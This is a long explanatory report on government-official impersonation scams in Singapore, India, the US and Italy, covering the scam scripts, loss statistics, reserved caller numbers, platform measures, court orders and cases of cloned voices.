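On 24 November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to close this gap within six days. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), the companies had to prevent accounts and group chats from displaying names that imitate gov.sg or a government agency, or else filter out messages from them. They also had to hide the profile names of unknown senders, or show them less prominently than the phone number. The second requirement is more robust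 because it works even when a company fails to recognise a name as an imitation.

The police had already seen more than 120 scams on these services that imitated SingPost. The ministry cited no case involving gov.sg itself, so for government names the order was mainly a precaution. It rested on the Online Criminal Harms Act, a 2023 law under which a company that ignores such an order without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and up to S$100,000 more for each day it continues after conviction. (A Singapore dollar was worth just under 80 US cents in April 2026.)

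Apple and Google said they would comply. Google presented the work as an addition to its existing spam filters, tech360.tv reported. Three months later, the police were still assessing whether the companies had complied with the order, junior home affairs minister Goh (2026) told parliament in *Committee of Supply Debate 2026*.

In August 2026 the government extended the requirement through a police code for seven messaging and conferencing services, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Google Meet. The services had until 30 September to stop accounts from imitating the government through profile names or pictures, according to *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. A bill that reached its second reading in September would raise the maximum penalty to S$10 million.

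In September 2025 the police ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to act against fake Facebook advertisements and accounts that used videos or images of certain senior office holders. Scams that imitated those people then became less common, but criminals began impersonating others whom the order did not cover, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). This shift is more direct evidence of displacement than the British counts of scam reports, because the police watched the same platform before and after the first order. A second order followed in January 2026.

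### Blocked calls, ScamShield and the list of things officials never do

Since 2019 Singapore's phone companies have blocked calls that display commonly imitated local numbers, such as emergency hotlines and agencies' lines. Since 2020 they have also used pattern recognition to catch automated calls. Chee (2026) reports in *Police calls will soon come from a new 6000-0999 number* that they also stop calls from abroad that imitate Singapore numbers. In the first half of 2026 they blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls and 11 million potential scam texts.

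Subscribers can also block all calls from abroad, and more than 1.3 million have done so. This stops genuine calls as well as fake ones, so the Ministry of Digital Development and Information recommends it only to people who expect no calls from overseas.

ScamShield, a government app, blocks calls from known scam numbers and filters texts. People have installed it 1.61 million times since an improved version came out in August 2024. Users report suspicious numbers, and the authorities add those they verify to the app's blocklist. A number nobody has reported yet can still get through, which is a problem when criminals can obtain new numbers quickly.

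The ScamShield helpline, 1799, opened in September 2024 and now runs 24 hours a day. By February 2026 it was receiving about 500 calls a day, roughly 85 per cent of them from people checking a possible scam, according to Goh. The helpline makes the call-back check easier because people need to remember only one short number rather than find the right agency's. But they have to doubt the original caller before they will ring it. Criminals also exploit the reputation of such services. In May 2024 the Singapore Police Force warned of scammers who posed as officers of its Anti-Scam Centre and asked people to help with investigations (*Police Advisory On Government Official Impersonation Scam Variant*, 2024).

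The government has a standard list of things its officials never do on the phone, which includes asking people to transfer money, disclose bank login details or install apps from unofficial stores. Officials also never transfer a call to the police, except when someone rings the emergency number 995, according to GovBenefits' *Beware of impersonation scams* (2026). This last rule is aimed at scams in which one caller hands the victim to another.

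By July 2026 the police version of the list also covered handing over money, luxury watches, gold or cryptocurrency, and borrowing from licensed moneylenders. The Singapore Police Force had warned about such loans a month earlier in its *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams That Involve Obtaining Loans* (2026). A list of specific requests will always lag behind what criminals ask for, although the general rule against transferring money already covers most of it.

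### Impersonation rose while other scams fell

The figures below are mainly police figures. The counts for 2023 and 2024 come from GovInsider and The Straits Times' *New prefixed number for calls from police* (2026), and those for 2025 come from the Singapore Police Force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025*. The half-year figures come from Mothership (2025) and Chua's *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (2026).

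| Period | Government impersonation cases | Government impersonation losses | Losses to all scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | almost 900 | at least S$67 million in part of the year | not given |
| 2024 | 1,504 | at least S$120 million in part of the year | S$1.1 billion |
| 2025 | 3,363 | S$242.9 million | S$913.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | not given | S$126.5 million | S$456.4 million, later S$500.2 million |
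| January–June 2026 | not given | S$90.8 million | S$410.6 million |

The part-year losses come from a joint police and central bank warning reported in Marketing-Interactive's *Rise in govt official impersonation scams in SG, says police and MAS*. The article compares 1,100 cases with 680 in the same period a year earlier, which is consistent with the years being 2024 and 2023.

In 2025, government impersonation made up 9 per cent of scam cases but 27 per cent of the money lost. The average loss was S$72,229. In the first half of 2026, losses to these scams were 28 per cent lower than the figure first published for the same months of 2025.

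Revisions make the fall in losses from all scams harder to measure. The police first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, then raised the figure to S$500.2 million because they had reclassified some cases. The 17.9 per cent fall they reported compares the first published figure for 2026 with the revised one for 2025. Comparing the first published figures for both years gives a fall of 10 per cent, and the 2026 figure may also be revised upward.

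The count of impersonation cases has a similar problem. Chee gives at least 3,380 for January to September 2025, more than the 3,363 the police had published for the whole year. Reclassification probably explains this too, in which case the rise in 2025 was even steeper than the table shows. In the first nine months of 2026, the police counted at least 3,230 cases, only 4 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and S$142.5 million in losses. About S$52 million of that was lost from July to September, more than the average for the previous two quarters. Cases in which the criminal posed as a police officer rose from 1,010 to 1,310.

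Chua reports that 94 per cent of impersonation cases in the first half of 2026 involved phone calls, which a sender name on texts can't affect. The growth in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that gov.sg failed to protect texts. How many cases the sender name prevented is unclear, because that depends on how many began with a text before July 2024.

The emphasis on online platforms may explain why other scams fell first. More than 80 per cent of scam cases in 2025 started on platforms such as Facebook and Carousell, a marketplace for second-hand goods, according to Goh. Scams on the services the government had brought under the 2023 law fell by 36.5 per cent in 2025. People who pose as officials mostly phone their victims, so rules for Facebook pages would not have stopped them.

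### The shop assistant and the police officer

The police describe a script with two callers. The first claims to work for a bank, an insurer or a phone company and reports a suspicious card payment or a phone contract in the victim's name. When the victim denies knowing about it, the caller transfers them to someone posing as an official from the police, the central bank or the Ministry of Law. The second caller accuses the victim of a crime such as money laundering.

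In 2026 criminals varied the first caller, the official they impersonated and the phone number. All the figures in this table are minimums except the losses linked to phone numbers beginning with 3, which are approximate.

| Variant | Period in 2026 | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials from the Ministry of Law | February to late April | 98 | S$8.5 million | S$87,000 |
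| Immigration and Chinese officials | January to mid-August | 72 | S$6.1 million | S$85,000 |
| Staff of the retailer Harvey Norman, then officials | January to September | 119 | S$4.8 million | S$40,000 |
| Calls from numbers beginning with 3 | May to mid-July | 12 | S$274,000 | S$23,000 |
| Staff of the mobile operator SIMBA, then officials | October | 59 | S$1.3 million | S$22,000 |

The Ministry of Law figures come from *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February* (Andres, 2026). The other figures come from police advisories, which also show where the criminals adapted to earlier defences.

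The Harvey Norman calls described in the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams* (2026) begin with a purchase that the victim never made. In *Did you really buy a TV from Harvey Norman?*, Lai (2026) describes a call to a man she or he calls Lucas. The caller knew his first name and said the shop was about to deliver his television. Lucas asked what his own home address was, and the caller named a different part of the city. This reversed the usual check, because the caller had to give an answer that the citizen already knew. It worked because the criminal had only part of Lucas's data, and a caller who had his address would have passed. Harvey Norman logged 1,588 scam-related inquiries between May and 10 September, many more than the 119 cases that the police counted from January. Some of those people were probably checking a call with the shop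 before paying anyone.

The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Impersonation Of Officials* (2026) describes a variant in which criminals posed as immigration officials and also as officials from China. Singapore's gov.sg name does not help people judge whether someone claiming to represent a foreign government is genuine.

The numbers beginning with 3 have eight digits, like other Singapore numbers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Telephone Numbers* (2026). Blocking foreign calls that imitate local numbers doesn't stop a caller who has obtained a real local line. Criminals seem to be using many such lines. The police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines in 2025, over twice as many as the year before, according to The Online Citizen's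 *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), though some of that increase may reflect more police effort. In February 2026 the government limited each person to ten SIM cards on monthly contracts across all operators, down from ten per operator.

In October, criminals posed as SIMBA staff, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of SIMBA Staff* (2026). The first three rows of the table and the calls from numbers beginning with 3 account for about 300 of the 3,230 impersonation cases up to September, so they are better evidence of the criminals' methods than of how common each method is.

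### Why a name on texts doesn't protect a phone call

People can look for the gov.sg sender name on a text, but a phone call shows only a number. Until November 2026, Singapore's police called people from many different landlines and mobiles, so an unfamiliar number was not evidence that a call was fake. The lack of an accompanying gov.sg text was not evidence either, because people had no reason to expect one with every call.

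The two-caller script makes the supposed official even harder to check. The first caller claims to work for a shop or a bank, so the victim has no reason to think about the rules for officials. When the "police officer" comes on the line, the phone shows no new number that might look wrong. By then, the victim may also want to talk to the police, because someone appears to have misused their identity.

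On 2 November 2026 the police began making all their calls from one reserved number, 6000 0999 (Singapore Police Force, *Know Who's Calling*, 2026). They now follow each call with a gov.sg text, even if nobody answers. The text usually names the officer and includes a contact number if the officer wants the person to call back. This links the protected name to phone calls for the first time.

The text gives people a reason to trust a genuine police call, and they increasingly need one. Opposition MP He Ting Ru told parliament that most people know someone who refuses calls from unknown numbers (*Speech by He Ting Ru On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, 2026). The text gives less protection against a fake call, because the victim has to notice that no text has arrived, perhaps while the caller is pressing them to act. Other agencies are due to adopt similar numbers, but until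 they do, people can't use this check on a caller who claims to be from the Ministry of Law.

### Why victims transfer the money themselves

In 81.8 per cent of scam cases in 2025, criminals persuaded victims to make the payment themselves and never took control of their accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The share was still about eight in ten in the first half of 2026. These figures cover all scams, including some that by nature involve voluntary payment, such as the sale of trading cards that never arrive.

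In government impersonation scams, a fake official accuses the victim of a crime and tells them to move their money to a "safe account" while the police investigate. A victim who believes this thinks they are cooperating with the police and protecting their savings, so they see no reason to stop.

Bank security is poorly suited to stopping this fraud because passwords and login codes check that the account's owner is making the transfer, which is true in these cases. Singapore has made logins harder to steal. In July 2026, for example, its national digital identity service, Singpass, introduced passkeys, which don't work on fake websites. Better account protection may push criminals towards persuading owners to transfer the money themselves, though the police figures don't show how much of the high share this explains.

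A bank can still delay an unusual transfer, and staff from seven major banks work alongside the police at the Anti-Scam Centre to stop such payments. But criminals have found ways to give banks less chance to intervene. Between June and August 2025 the police recorded at least 384 cases in which someone collected cash or valuables in person, with losses of S$20.2 million, according to MS News' *At least 384 Government impersonation scams in S'pore since June 2025* (2025). In spring 2026 criminals told victims to deposit cash at machines or to hand over bank cards with their PINs. The police counted 68 of these cases, with losses of S$5.4 million, according to their *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Cash Transfers Or Deposits* (Singapore Police Force, 2026). These changes resemble the IRS callers' move from prepaid cards to iTunes gift cards.

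Chua reports that the authorities have also begun to restrict the accounts of victims who insist on paying. This protects people whose mistaken belief no caller ID or sender name could correct in time, but it also lets the state stop people from spending their own money as they wish. Four in ten victims of government impersonation in the first half of 2026 were 65 or older.

### Police evidence of deepfakes

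Goh told parliament in February 2026 that the police had seen criminals use deepfakes to pose as senior executives and government officials on live video calls. The fake officials told victims to transfer money for supposed business payments. In a September speech, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Goh (2026) described a victim who lost S$4.9 million to people posing as senior officials on WhatsApp and other platforms, but did not say whether they used synthetic voices or video. Goh gave no count of deepfake cases in either speech.

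Most of the scam script that the police describe doesn't require voice cloning, because victims don't know the supposed officials' voices. In April 2026 the Singapore Police Force warned of scammers posing as its officers on Google Meet (*Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Google Meet Video Calls*, 2026), but a person in a fake uniform could make such a call without AI.

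## India's "digital arrest" scams and reserved numbers for official calls

In India, the fake police call is known as a "digital arrest". The caller poses as an officer of the police, customs, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI, the national investigative police) or the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering. The caller says that a parcel, a bank account or the victim's Aadhaar (national identity number) is linked to a serious crime. The victim is supposedly under arrest and must stay on a video call for hours or days, tell nobody, and send money as bail or for "verification".

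Indian law has no procedure called "digital arrest". *Digital arrest* (Ashish, 2026), written by a serving police officer, explains the actual rules. Police must tell a relative or another nominated person about an arrest, the arrested person may meet a lawyer during interrogation, and police normally can't hold anyone for more than 24 hours without judicial authority. A supposed officer who forbids a call to the family is therefore breaking the law, but only someone who knows the law will notice.

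### The couple in Ambala

Shashi and Harish Sachdeva are retired government employees living in Ambala, a city in the northern state of Haryana. In 2025 a 15,000-rupee payment meant for their son-in-law went to a stranger's account, and they visited the bank to correct it. Soon afterwards, a caller told them that criminals were misusing their Aadhaar and that they were key suspects in a huge money-laundering case. Ritika Jain's *The Digital Arrest Scam That Made India's Supreme Court Take Note* (2025) treats the bank visit as the trigger but doesn't establish how the callers could have known about it.

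From 3 September, men posing as police, CBI and Enforcement Directorate officers watched the couple by video. Harish told Jain that they needed permission even to use the bathroom. The Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2025), an order of 17 October, describes the documents the callers used to back up their story. A "freeze order" carried a file number and cited the money-laundering law. An "arrest order" had the stamp of an Enforcement Directorate officer and a court stamp, and a "surveillance order" had forged judges' signatures. One document used the name of a real Supreme Court judge. The couple transferred 10.55 million rupees, about $118,000, in several payments, partly from gold they had cashed in.

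Harish left the house during those days to buy milk and to attend a neighbour's prayer service for a friend who had died, while the criminals timed his absence to the second. They also knew which rickshaw driver he had spoken to, and they threatened the couple's granddaughter. He could have asked someone for help, but he was too afraid. The scam ended on 16 September, when the couple's daughter helped them switch off the phone. The couple think the criminals had messaged her after concluding that there was no more money to take.

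Recognising the scam at the start does not always protect the victim either. In 2023 Shweta Arya took a call at work in Gurgaon, near Delhi, from someone posing as a customs officer, who claimed to have found 16 passports and 58 debit cards in her parcel. She guessed it was a scam but stayed on the line to see where it would lead. The callers sent her home, had her install Skype and kept her on it for eight days while they emptied her savings. A friend got through and told her how to disconnect. Police at first refused to register her complaint, and it took her 20 days to get a case opened.

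### Costumes, sets and the question of AI

Ashish describes scammers using police uniforms, fake identity cards, official logos, simulated offices and extra callers who play senior officers. WhatsApp investigated the accounts behind the scam and gave its findings to the Supreme Court. It found that most of the accounts targeting Indians operated from scam centres in Southeast Asia, particularly Cambodia, according to Bar and Bench's *WhatsApp banned 9,400 accounts used for digital arrest scams in 2026*. The accounts used display names such as "Delhi Police" and "CBI", with official-looking logos as profile pictures.

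These accounts describe people in costume with forged papers, and none mentions AI-made faces or voices. The complaint totals given to parliament and the court don't count AI cases separately, so some of those cases may have involved AI. But the scammers have little need for it, since the Sachdevas had never seen the officers who were supposedly investigating them. A copied face or voice would help more if the criminals staged a hearing before a judge the victim knew from television.

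AI might matter more for reducing staff costs. A scammer has to play the officer for as long as the victim stays on camera, which in Ambala was most of a fortnight. If software could do some of the watching and talking, a scam centre could hold more victims at once with the same staff.

### Complaints and losses

The figures for 2022 to February 2025 come from a home ministry reply to the upper house of parliament, Rajya Sabha (2025). Later figures come from the ministry's reports to the Supreme Court, as cited in SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call "Kill Switch"* and Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026). The monthly and average figures are calculated from these figures.

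| Period | Complaints | Complaints per month | Losses (billion rupees) | Average loss (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | 3,300 | 0.91 | 23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 5,100 | 3.39 | 56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 10,300 | 19.36 | 157,000 |
| January–February 2025 | 17,718 | 8,900 | 2.10 | 119,000 |
| All of 2025 | 58,239 | 4,900 | not given | not given |
| January–June 2026 | 16,377 | 2,700 | not given | not given |
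| January–August 2026 | over 21,900 | 2,700 | over 6.47 | 295,000 |

At the late-2025 rate of about 90 rupees to the dollar, losses were about $216 million in 2024 and $72 million in the first eight months of 2026.

Complaints per month fell by almost three-quarters between 2024 and 2026, but losses per month only halved, because the average loss nearly doubled. The criminals may now concentrate on people with more savings. The ministry may also have changed which crimes it counts. In March 2025 its category was "digital arrest scams and related cyber crimes", and if officials have since removed some of the related crimes, complaints would fall and the average loss could rise without any change in the scam.

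Two reported totals lead to very different estimates of digital arrest losses in 2025. *Apex Court Hands CBI Nationwide Probe of $335 Million Digital Arrest Scams*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the Supreme Court heard that year that victims had lost nearly 30 billion rupees. Subtracting the losses for 2022 to 2024 leaves about 6 billion for 2025 up to that point. But officials quoted in Sharma's *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years* attributed nearly 8 per cent of six years' cyber-fraud losses to digital arrests. That is about 42 billion rupees, which would leave as much as 19 billion for 2025, almost the same as in 2024.

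Complaints began to fall before the Supreme Court took up the matter in October 2025. They averaged about 4,050 a month from March to December, less than half the rate in January and February. Even if all of these complaints had been made by the end of September, the average from March to September would have been no more than 5,800 a month, still below the rate in the first two months.

Several earlier measures could have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects. By March 2025 the home ministry's cybercrime centre had blocked more than 83,668 WhatsApp accounts and 3,962 Skype accounts, according to Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 1,935 Cr To Digital Arrest Scams In 2024*. In October 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned about the scam in his monthly radio programme, and the telecoms department introduced a system against spoofed calls from abroad.

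### A number range for genuine calls

Most Indian banks have phoned customers from ordinary ten-digit mobile numbers, which look the same as a criminal's. On 23 December 2024 the Department of Telecommunications reserved numbers beginning with 1600 for central and state government bodies and for banks, insurers and other financial firms. These organisations are to use them for service and transactional calls, such as a query about a payment. Eight days later the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) told phone companies to start allocating the numbers.

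The range is the opposite of a Do Not Originate list, because only approved organisations can obtain its numbers. It gives people a reason to answer, which a block can't do, and unlike the letter in signed caller ID, the number is visible to the person being called.

In November 2025, TRAI found that adoption by financial firms had stayed low despite several awareness campaigns, and that most of them still used ten-digit mobile numbers (TRAI, 2025). On 19 November it therefore announced deadlines, starting with firms supervised by the central bank and by the securities and pension regulators (TRAI, 2025). Insurers had until 15 February 2026, according to a December release (TRAI, 2025). Moneylife's *TRAI Mandates Financial Institutions to Adopt '1600' Number Series* reports that about 485 organisations had by then taken more than 2,800 numbers.

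These deadlines apply to financial firms and don't require police forces or tax offices to use the range. Government bodies can use it, but it isn't clear that a detective's call about a case counts as a "service" call.

A reserved range works only if people know it and notice when a call comes from another number. The second is harder because people must notice that something is missing, as with the text that follows a Singapore police call. A call from outside the range is also sound evidence of a scam only if every genuine caller uses the range. While most banks were still phoning from mobiles, a customer who rejected every "bank" call from an ordinary number would have rejected mostly genuine calls from those banks. The same habit will protect customers once every bank has moved, so the range's value depends on all organisations adopting it, including the last.

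The 1600 range also covers many kinds of caller. Singapore's police call from a single number that no one else uses, but a 1600 call could come from a pension fund or a ministry. In August 2026 the regulator added another range, 1601, for utilities, couriers and logistics firms. It kept the two separate because calls from government and financial bodies are more sensitive (TRAI, 2026). The separation is sensible, since many digital arrests begin with a story about a parcel, but people now have to remember two very similar prefixes and which callers use each.

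### Foreign calls that show Indian numbers

A scam centre in Cambodia can make its calls look local by displaying an Indian number. As in Britain, the networks can't block every such call, because some come from customers who are travelling abroad.

To counter spoofed calls, India's telecoms department introduced the Centralised International Out Roamer system in October 2024. It helps phone companies distinguish these calls from those of genuine subscribers roaming abroad. The Supreme Court of India recorded the system's introduction in an order of 9 February (*In Re*, 2026) and told the government to issue formal rules for it within three weeks.

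The check covers calls from abroad that display a false number, but not calls from a real Indian SIM card. Criminals use SIM boxes, which resemble the SIM farms that Britain has banned but turn internet calls from abroad into local ones. The person who answers sees a genuine Indian number. Controls on who can obtain SIM cards therefore matter. In December 2025 the Supreme Court criticised phone companies for an "alarming, negligent, and irresponsible attitude" in issuing them, especially when issuing several in one name. A government committee has since told the companies to block suspicious SIMs within two to three hours, because fraudulent calls often start soon after a card is activated.

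### When the call moves to WhatsApp

Scammers often use the phone network only to make first contact. Once the victim agrees to continue on WhatsApp or Skype, the call travels as internet data, and the phone companies' number ranges and roaming checks no longer apply. The screen shows a name and picture that the account holder chose. The reserved 1600 numbers could at most have helped during the first minutes, when the victim might have noticed that the call came from some other number. After that, the victim judges the caller by the "officer" in uniform and the forged order on the screen instead of by caller ID.

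WhatsApp has to supply its own checks, and it has begun to do so. In 12 weeks from January 2026, it banned more than 9,400 accounts linked to digital arrests, more than twice the roughly 3,800 that government agencies had flagged. It now uses software that compares profile pictures with official logos and a language model trained to spot new scam patterns. It also told the court that it was introducing warnings on suspicious first messages, showing the age of unknown accounts and hiding profile photos in risky cases. WhatsApp predicted a "material and observable decline" in these scams, but by August complaints had not fallen further and were still arriving at about 2,700 a month.

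The government also wants to require SIM binding, under which a messaging account works only while the SIM card it was registered with is in the phone. At present someone can register an account with an Indian number and then run it from another country without the card. The government told the Supreme Court in February 2026 that it was moving towards this requirement (LatestLaws' *Centre tells SC* (2026)). By April WhatsApp had agreed to implement it and to add safeguards against prolonged scam calls (Informist's *WhatsApp to implement SIM binding, block device IDs in digital arrest cases* (2026)). Criminals could still carry Indian SIM cards to Cambodia, but they would need one for every account, and blocking the card would disable the account.

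### The Supreme Court's intervention

The Sachdevas wrote to the Supreme Court on 21 September 2025. On 17 October the court opened a case on its own initiative, saying it would normally have left the matter to the state police but was "aghast" that criminals had forged orders in its name. On 1 December, the Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2025) made the CBI the lead agency for digital arrest cases. It told messaging platforms to preserve data and give it to investigators, and it allowed police to freeze accounts holding suspected proceeds before formally registering a case.

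The CBI then took on only cases with losses of at least 100 million rupees. The Sachdevas, whose case prompted the effort, lost about a tenth of that. By August 2026 the bureau had registered ten digital arrest cases, and in one of them it found 238 victims. A high threshold for single cases can miss scams that harm many people, and the government committee has asked the bureau to consider lowering it and adding together losses caused by the same network.

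On 4 August 2026 the court asked the government to study a "kill switch" that would cut off audio and video calls after a set time. It asked for a note on feasibility, safeguards and alternatives. A forced break could give a victim time to ring a relative, and both Arya and the Sachdevas got free once someone they trusted reached them. But Harish Sachdeva had breaks and still went back to the camera, and a criminal can call again. A time limit would also cut off families, doctors and businesses on long calls.

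Slowing down transfers may be more promising. The cybercrime centre estimates that 80 to 82 per cent of the mule accounts that receive and pass on stolen money in these and similar frauds operate for less than a day. A bank that reacts to a complaint the next morning is therefore usually too late. The court told the central bank to adopt a standard procedure for temporary holds on suspicious accounts and to introduce delayed crediting of transfers.

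Victims have recovered little so far. By August 2026, the government's restoration scheme had returned about 180 million rupees in 36,290 cases, or about 5,000 rupees per case. The central bank's draft compensation rules would cover only losses of up to 50,000 rupees and pay at most 25,000 rupees, once in a lifetime. But the average digital arrest complaint in 2026 involved nearly 300,000 rupees.

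*What Kind Of People Believe They Can Get Arrested On Mobile?* (Jain, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the court proposed making banks compensate victims and asked for the central bank's view. The title quotes the Chief Justice, Surya Kant. Victims in these cases believed a fake officer they could see and a fake court order they could read, though his question is a fair one about the law of arrest. *Supreme Court Directs WhatsApp And Other Intermediaries To Inform Measures* (Anjum, 2026) reports that the following month the court told WhatsApp and similar services to set out the measures they planned to take.

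## Cloned voices of senior officials, 2023–2026

The officers in India's digital arrests were strangers to their victims, but a minister's colleagues, donors and foreign counterparts know the minister's voice, and some expect to hear from the minister directly. Since at least 2023, impostors posing as senior American officials have sent such people texts and AI-generated voice messages, according to the FBI's alert of 19 December 2025, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*.

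### From a text to a private app

The FBI first warned of the campaign in May 2025 and dated its start to that April. In December it moved the start back to 2023 and gave a fuller list of the people impersonated, which included senior state officials, White House and cabinet-level officials, and members of Congress. The earlier date may only mean that the bureau had since connected older reports to the campaign. CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* reports that the bureau did not specify how many people or groups were involved. *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025) reports that the bureau did not immediately answer when a reporter asked in May how many people had received messages. Neither alert gives a total for victims or losses, so the size of the campaign is unknown.

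In most cases the first contact is an ordinary text message. The FBI reproduces one that proposes a call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and gives a number for it. The impostor chats briefly about a subject the target knows well and almost immediately asks to move to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. The conversation there may turn to trade or security policy, a possible meeting with the president, or a seat on a company's board. These offers give the impostor a reason to ask for sensitive documents, since a candidate for a board seat might expect to be vetted. Impostors have asked targets for copies of their passports, money transfers to foreign banks, and introductions to people the targets know.

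Some impostors ask for an authentication code, the short number a service sends to confirm a login or a new device. If the target reads it out, the impostor can copy the target's contact list. The impostor then messages those contacts, posing as the last victim or as someone else they would expect to hear from. In May the FBI also described links that supposedly opened the new platform but gave the impostor access to the target's account. With that access, the impostor can use the real account instead of imitating it.

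### How software copies a voice

A speech generator learns from transcribed recordings of thousands of people. It learns how written words become sounds, which is much the same for all speakers of a language, and how speakers differ in pitch, tone, accent and rhythm. To copy a new person's voice, it therefore only has to work out how that voice differs from the ones it learned from.

One common design for voice-cloning software converts a short sample of a voice into a list of numbers that describe it, then uses those numbers to generate new text in that voice. Another treats the sample as the start of a recording and predicts how the same speaker would sound saying the new text. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described a system of the second type, VALL-E, that worked from a three-second sample. Related software changes a speaker's voice into someone else's as they talk, so an impersonator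 can hold a live conversation.

If a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, criminals can copy almost anyone who has posted a video. Officials are more exposed because their speeches, interviews and hearings provide hours of clear audio of one identified speaker, and they can't stop producing it without giving up part of their job. More audio also lets the software copy habits of emphasis that a few seconds would miss. But a speech doesn't show how a minister talks to an old friend, and the software copies only the sound, so the impostor still has to know what the minister would say.

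### The calls in Guido Crosetto's name

In early February 2025, some of Italy's richest businesspeople received calls from people claiming to work for the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or to be Crosetto himself. Some of the calls appeared to come from government offices in Rome. Italian press reports named the designer Giorgio Armani and Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, among those approached. The callers said the government needed about €1 million to free Italian journalists held in the Middle East, asked for a transfer to an account in Hong Kong, and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. The story was topical because Iran had released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala only weeks earlier.

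Moratti sent nearly €1 million. Italian police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it within days. Crosetto said he learned of the scam when an acquaintance asked him why his office wanted a phone number. He then made it public to warn others.

The use of AI is not firmly established in this case. Investigators suspected a cloned voice, and the press generally called it one, but that is based on how the voice sounded to people who believed they were talking to the minister. A good mimic could have made the same calls. The calls stayed on the phone network, so controls on caller ID might have helped. In August 2025 Italy began blocking calls from abroad that display Italian landline numbers, which would have stopped the calls showing Rome numbers if the callers were abroad.

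### The messages in Susie Wiles's name

In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that federal authorities were investigating texts and calls to senators, governors and business executives from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some of those who got calls heard a voice that sounded like hers. The impostor asked one member of Congress for a list of people President Trump could pardon, and asked someone else for a cash transfer. The newspaper did not report that anyone paid.

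Wiles had told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, which would explain how the impostor knew whom to approach. Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* describes a closely matching case without naming her and also attributes it to a compromised contact list. The theft fits the method in the FBI's alerts, though the FBI has not said whether the same people were responsible.

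Several recipients noticed something was wrong. The messages did not come from Wiles's number, some were oddly formal or ungrammatical, and the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself. Officials believed the impostor had used AI for the voice. This is better evidence than in the Crosetto case because it came from people close to the investigation, but the newspaper reported a belief, not a forensic result.

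### The messages in Marco Rubio's name

In July 2025 the State Department sent its diplomats a cable warning that someone was using AI-generated audio and texts to impersonate Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The Washington Post, which obtained the cable, reported that the impostor had contacted at least five people in mid-June: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of them and invited one by text to talk there. The department thought the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. It did not disclose what the messages said.

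AI use is best established in the Rubio case, because the government stated it in an official document. The attempt seems to have failed, since an American official told the Associated Press that the hoaxes were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. Biometric Update says that realism delayed detection in both the Rubio and the White House cases, but it gives no evidence, and accounts of people who noticed mistakes in the messages from "Wiles" suggest otherwise. These are only the attempts that officials discovered, and a more convincing one might have gone unreported.

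### Why phone controls stop at the app

The impostor's Signal account used the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". If the impostor had put that address in the From line of an email, DMARC could have led the receiving server to reject the message. But Signal lets users type anything as their display name.

Signal calls, like the WhatsApp calls used in India's digital arrests, bypass Do Not Originate lists, signed caller ID and sender-name registers. Opening a Signal account requires a phone number that can receive a code, but any such number will do, and since 2024 Signal has by default hidden the number from people who don't already have it.

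Phone networks can block texts that contain known scam links, but Signal and WhatsApp can't screen messages this way because encryption prevents the companies from reading them. WhatsApp can still compare profile pictures with police logos, as it has done in India. Signal also encrypts profile names and pictures, so it can't check them against a list of ministers unless it changes its design.

The opening text does cross a phone network. The FBI says these texts typically come from software-generated numbers that belong to no particular phone or subscriber. A register of sender names doesn't cover these texts, and the recipient can learn little by looking up a number with no history.

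### What a known contact can confirm

The FBI advises people who receive such a message to find a number for the official independently and call it. If someone they know well contacts them from a new number or app, it advises checking through a channel they have already confirmed. Such call-back checks work even against a perfect clone. Crosetto discovered the Italian scam in a similar way, when someone who knew him asked him about the request.

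The check works best for relatives and colleagues, who already have the official's number. A businessman who has never met the minister must go through the ministry and persuade staff to ask the minister. He may also worry about offending the minister, or losing time if he thinks hostages are in danger.

A familiar account is good evidence of identity only while its owner controls it, and the impostors try to take accounts over. If someone asks a stolen account "Is this really you?", the impostor will answer. Phoning the person is safer than replying in the app, and asking about something the real person would know is safer still. The impostor posing as Wiles revealed, without being tested, that they did not know something she would have known.

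The FBI also suggests that families agree on a secret word, and Biometric Update reports that some officials recommend the same for teams. A secret word helps against cloning because it doesn't appear in any speech. It only works between people who have agreed on one in advance, so it doesn't protect most people an official contacts for the first time.

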